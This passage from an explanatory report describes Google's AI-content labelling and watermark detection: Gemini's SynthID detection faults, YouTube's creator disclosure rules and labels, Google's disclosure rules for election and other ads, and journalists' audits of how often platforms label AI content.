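Someone had almost certainly doctored the photograph. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, said that the activist had not cried, and a White House spokesperson responded to questions with "The memes will continue." It was still unknown whether Google's AI had been used to alter the picture. Either the watermark reported in the first answer did not exist, or the third answer missed it. Outsiders had no easy way to find out which, because the portal was still closed to the public. The second answer was wrong in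 either case, and it was the most dangerous of the three because it presented a doctored picture as real.

#### The repeated results

The second incident has a much clearer explanation. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories got conflicting answers from Gemini about a video it was investigating. *Warning* describes the test that Schenk, the site's co-founder, then set up. Schenk had Gemini create a picture of a confused-looking robot and turn it into a short video, and used a phone photo and a video clip of a person for comparison.

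Schenk opened four Gemini chats and uploaded two files to each, one after the other, asking each time whether the file had a SynthID watermark. Two chats used photos and two used videos. In each pair, one chat began with the real file and the other with the AI-generated one. In all four, Gemini's answer about the second file repeated its answer about the first. A real photo uploaded after an AI picture therefore appeared to have a watermark, and an AI picture uploaded after a real photo appeared to have none. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files, and it also occurred when the first file was an image and the second a video.

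Each time, an on-screen message indicated that Gemini was contacting the detection tool. Schenk suspected that the mix-up occurred between the detector and the chatbot's reply, and pointed out that OpenAI had built its checker as a separate website. This is plausible, and it is a reason to prefer Google's new portal, which shows a result without a chatbot's interpretation. Schenk advised users to start a new chat for every file until Google fixed the fault. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this.

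No published evidence shows that this July fault caused the conflicting answers in January, and the symptoms don't match well. The fault made Gemini repeat one result for different files, whereas The Intercept got different results when it checked the same file.

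## Labels on Gemini images, YouTube videos and advertisements

A disclosure label can inform people who would never think to check a file for a watermark or signed record. Google has put such labels on Gemini images, beside YouTube videos and in advertisements, but it often lets the user, creator or advertiser decide whether a label appears.

### The visible mark on Gemini images

By November 2025, images from the Gemini app carried a small visible logo, the Gemini "sparkle". When Google launched the Nano Banana Pro model that month, it removed the logo for AI Ultra subscribers, according to PhoneArena's *Google upgrades their image creation with Nano Banana Pro*. The logo stayed on other users' images. In 2026 Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who runs Gemini, asked users for their biggest complaints and got thousands of replies. Android Authority reported that removing the logo was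 among the ten most common requests.

Woodward granted the request on 14 August 2026. Users can now switch off the visible mark on images, on videos from the Omni model and on songs from Lyria. Thurrott's *Google Gemini users can now hide watermarks on their AI generated media* (2026) reported that the option was coming first to Gemini and Flow, another of Google's creative apps, and then to Search. The option is not available in countries where the law requires a visible mark, such as China. The SynthID watermark and the Content Credentials stay in the file even when the visible mark is off.

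Woodward called the change a "papercut fixed" (a small annoyance removed) and a balance between "creative control and safety". TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's images have no visible mark either. It also warned that AI content would become harder to spot, and suggested it might now make more sense to assume everything is AI. Gizmodo's *Google Opens the Gates of AI Slop Hell* complained that people who churn out low-quality AI content no longer even need to crop out the logo.

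Gizmodo's complaint also shows that the logo did little to stop anyone determined to deceive, since cropping it out takes seconds. It was useful when someone casually shared a picture without removing the logo and the next viewer noticed it. How much of that benefit is lost depends on how many people use the new setting.

Earlier that month Google had been more cautious with Google Earth. It withdrew an AI image generator from the product after journalists, media-literacy experts and open-source investigators, who use Google Earth to debunk suspect footage, warned that people could abuse it. Google stressed that the generated images carried a watermark and did not appear to other users in the main Google Earth view, but it removed the tool while it worked on "stronger guardrails", according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026).

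### What YouTube creators must disclose

The person who uploads a YouTube video is mainly responsible for labelling it, a duty YouTube introduced in 2024. At first, most labels appeared only in the expanded description, but videos on sensitive subjects also had a label on the video itself. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* gave health, news, elections and finance as examples of these subjects. *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, an earlier version of YouTube's help page, added ongoing conflicts and natural disasters.

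In May 2026, YouTube stopped reserving prominent labels for sensitive subjects. According to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), every video with photorealistic or meaningfully altered AI content now gets the same label, directly below the player or, for Shorts, on top of the video. Labels for animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content stay in the expanded description.

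The current rule, in YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, requires creators to disclose AI content that does any of the following:

- makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't;
- alters footage of a real event or place;
- shows a realistic scene that never happened;
- consists mainly of AI-generated music.

When uploading a video, creators answer Yes or No to a question about AI use. They don't have to disclose clearly unrealistic content, or minor edits such as beauty filters, colour correction, captions and sharpening. The previous rule covered realistic alterations made with any editing tool, but the current one covers only those made with AI. Someone who edits a speech without AI to reverse its meaning therefore no longer has to disclose the edit, though YouTube's general content rules still apply.

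Suppose a creator uploads a video in which a cloned voice makes a senator appear to admit taking bribes. The creator must disclose this, because a real person appears to say something they never said. Cloning one's own voice is exempt, so the senator could use a clone to dub a genuine speech into Spanish without a label. The label on the creator's video should appear below the player if the footage is realistic, but if the voice plays over a drawing, YouTube may treat the video as non-photorealistic and put the label in the description.

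The second video is an obvious cartoon of the senator riding a unicorn, which needs no disclosure. In the third, a presenter reads a script that AI drafted. YouTube exempts this as production assistance, even if the script is full of false claims, because the rule concerns how the pictures and sound were made.

#### Automatic labels and penalties

YouTube adds a label itself when the creator used YouTube's own AI tools, when Content Credentials show that the whole video is AI-generated, or when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI content that the creator has not declared. Labelling based on detection is new. Quartz (2026) reported the announcement on 27 May and described the detection as extra enforcement of creators' existing duty to declare such content.

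Creators can't remove a label that is based on YouTube's own tools, Content Credentials or a manual review. They can usually remove one that comes from automatic detection by changing their disclosure answer to No. This is fair to people whose real footage was wrongly flagged, but it also lets dishonest creators remove a correct label. They could also avoid the permanent label based on Content Credentials by stripping that metadata before uploading. A SynthID watermark would be harder to remove, but YouTube refers only to "internal signals" without saying whether it checks for the watermark.

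If creators consistently fail to disclose their use of AI, YouTube may label their videos itself, remove their content or suspend them from the YouTube Partner Programme, which pays creators. Honest creators have little reason to hide their use of AI, since YouTube promises that a label alone won't reduce a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. But penalties for repeated offences do little to deter someone who needs only one fake to spread. Outside pressure has also contributed to enforcement. Indicator's *AI labels* records that in February 2026 YouTube banned six channels and stopped four others from earning money after the publication reported on AI videos of invented court verdicts.

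YouTube introduced a separate label for AI-generated music in October 2026. *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that it covers both YouTube Music and the main app. The label applies to songs made primarily with generative AI, such as those with AI-generated composition and vocals. Two weeks later, Token Runner's *The Label That Isn't There* (2026) checked nine uploads by three acts that the music press had described as AI-made and found no labels. This is weak evidence that the labelling failed, because the rollout had only just begun and the site had no labelled song to test its method on.

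### The "captured with a camera" label

YouTube launched a label for genuine footage in October 2024. Tubefilter's *YouTube shares the deets about where its videos come from* (2024) reports that the first video to carry it came from the technology company Truepic, whose Jeff McGregor filmed at the San Diego Zoo's elephant enclosure, where the first video posted to YouTube was shot.

YouTube's "Captured with a camera" label requires a camera or app that signs its recordings using version 2.1 or later of the C2PA standard. YouTube reads the signed record when the creator uploads the file and adds the label to the expanded description. It can also name the signing authority, YouTube's term for the organisation that vouched for the information.

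YouTube's conditions allow no edits to the sound or picture, and even saving the file to a photo album that doesn't support the standard may break the provenance record. A typical news report, which combines shots from several recordings, could not qualify. Google's Pixel phones signed only photos at first.

Someone could also get the label dishonestly by filming a screen that shows a fake. YouTube considers such a video ineligible, but it relies on camera makers to detect the trick and acknowledges that their methods may vary. It also tells viewers that a missing label doesn't mean a video has been altered. Without the label, a resident's real footage of a flood would look much like any other upload. Even if the footage qualified, its label would be in the description, while a declared AI fake would have its label directly below the player.

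### Election advertisements

Google has had stricter disclosure rules for election advertisers than for most others. In September 2023 it announced that election advertisers would have to disclose synthetic content that misleadingly depicts real or realistic-looking people or events. The rule took effect in mid-November and covers images, video and audio, according to Google's *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023). It exempts cropping, colour correction and other edits that don't affect an ad's claims. Google spokesperson Michael Aciman said in Axios' *Google to require disclosure for AI in election ads* (2023) that the aim was to give voters "the information they need to make informed decisions".

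At first advertisers had to write the notice themselves. Since July 2024, Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) has required them to tick an "Altered or synthetic content" box in their campaign settings. Google then generates the notice for ads in feeds and Shorts on mobile phones, and for ads that play within videos on any device. In other formats, advertisers must still add a clear notice, such as "This image does not depict real events."

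The duty applies only in countries where Google verifies election advertisers. In March 2026, Google's *Political content* policy listed ten, including the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The duty also covers only ads that meet Google's definition of an election ad, which in the United States must feature a candidate, an officeholder, a party or a ballot measure. An ad that shows a fabricated riot but features none of these would fall outside the election rule, though Google's general ban on deceptive ads would still cover it.

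The checkbox also depends on the advertiser's honesty. Google can reject an individual ad without suspending the account. It gives at least seven days' warning before suspending an account for breaking the policy, so the threat of suspension may not deter violations in the last week of a campaign.

Google has stopped accepting almost all political ads in the EU. It announced the decision in November 2024 (Kroeber-Riel, *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, 2024), ahead of an EU regulation on political advertising that took effect in October 2025. Advertisers had to declare whether they intended to run political ads, and campaigns declared to include them stopped running in the EU on 22 September 2025 (PPC Land, *Google Ads API enforces new EU political advertising declarations*, 2025).

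Google's ban on political ads in the EU covers ads by or for political actors and ads designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) makes exceptions for official information about how to vote and for some communication by public authorities, if Google approves an application. The election-ad label therefore has almost no use in the EU. A political deepfake can still reach European voters as an ordinary YouTube video, which is subject to the rule for creators.

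### Other advertisements

Google expanded disclosure for other ads in July 2026. *Expanding AI transparency in ads* (Sharma, 2026) announced a "How this ad was made" panel that shows whether an advertiser used AI to create or edit an ad on Search, YouTube or Discover (Google's feed of suggested articles). Google fills in the panel automatically for ads made with its own generative tools and relies on advertisers to declare AI use in ads made elsewhere.

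Viewers have to open a menu on the ad to find the panel. Only some places require a notice on the ad itself. Google's *AI content labels*, a page for developers, lists the EU, India and New York state. The same AI-generated ad might therefore carry a visible label in Paris but not in London. Advertisers can also put their own labels directly on images and videos. Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) says these labels don't violate its existing ban on text overlays and watermarks in ads. It also warns that using Google's label setting doesn't guarantee compliance with the law.

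Google's advertising tools also add hidden provenance data, and Google's *AI Transparency in ads* describes both SynthID and C2PA data as part of the company's approach. This data gives Google a reliable basis for labelling ads made with its own tools, so it relies least on advertisers' disclosures for those ads.

### Do the labels appear?

Journalists have tested YouTube's labels by uploading AI content and recording what viewers would see. These tests did not cover advertisements.

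In October 2025 *The Washington Post* made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and posted it to eight platforms. The file carried Content Credentials that identified it as AI-generated. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that only YouTube labeled the video, with a notice in the expanded description that read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. Like the other platforms, YouTube removed the credentials from the published video, so viewers could not inspect them. Google spokesperson Christa Muldoon replied that Content Credentials were one part of the company's strategy and that "adoption will take time". Because the test used only one video, it could show that YouTube was able to read the credentials, but not how often it did so.

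Indicator ran a much larger audit over three weeks that autumn, described in *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (Mantzarlis and Dutta, 2025). Indicator published 516 posts with AI images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

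Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that YouTube labelled roughly 50%. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best with 67%, TikTok labelled about a third, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the autumn, and Google was attaching C2PA data more consistently.

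*AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), published by IPTC, a standards body for news media, helps explain YouTube's score of 50%. YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI but missed images from Meta, which marks its content with a different kind of metadata. LinkedIn recognised all the Google and OpenAI content and none of Meta's, so it scored 67%. If each company supplied a third of the files and YouTube missed all of Meta's, OpenAI content accounts for 33 of YouTube's 50 percentage points and Google content for the other 17. YouTube would then have missed about half of the content made with its parent company's tools.

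That estimate is rough, but the failure is hard to excuse because Google controls both the AI tools and the platform, and LinkedIn managed to read Google's marks. IPTC blames some of the inconsistency across platforms on Google and OpenAI using different versions of the C2PA standard. Mantzarlis found that the uploading device also made a difference. The audit took place before YouTube introduced automatic detection and moved its labels in May, so YouTube's current rate may be higher.

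### Do viewers take notice?

The Washington Post reported that Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated was an effective way to tell people it was fake. This supports the use of labels, but a video can still affect people who know it is fake. Someone might accept that a video of a senator confessing is synthetic and still trust the senator less.

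Patchy labelling could also mislead people about unlabelled content. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned in comments on the March audit that an incomplete system "may have unexpected consequences on online trust", as IPTC reported. If the implied truth effect holds on YouTube, labelling only some AI videos could make the rest more convincing.
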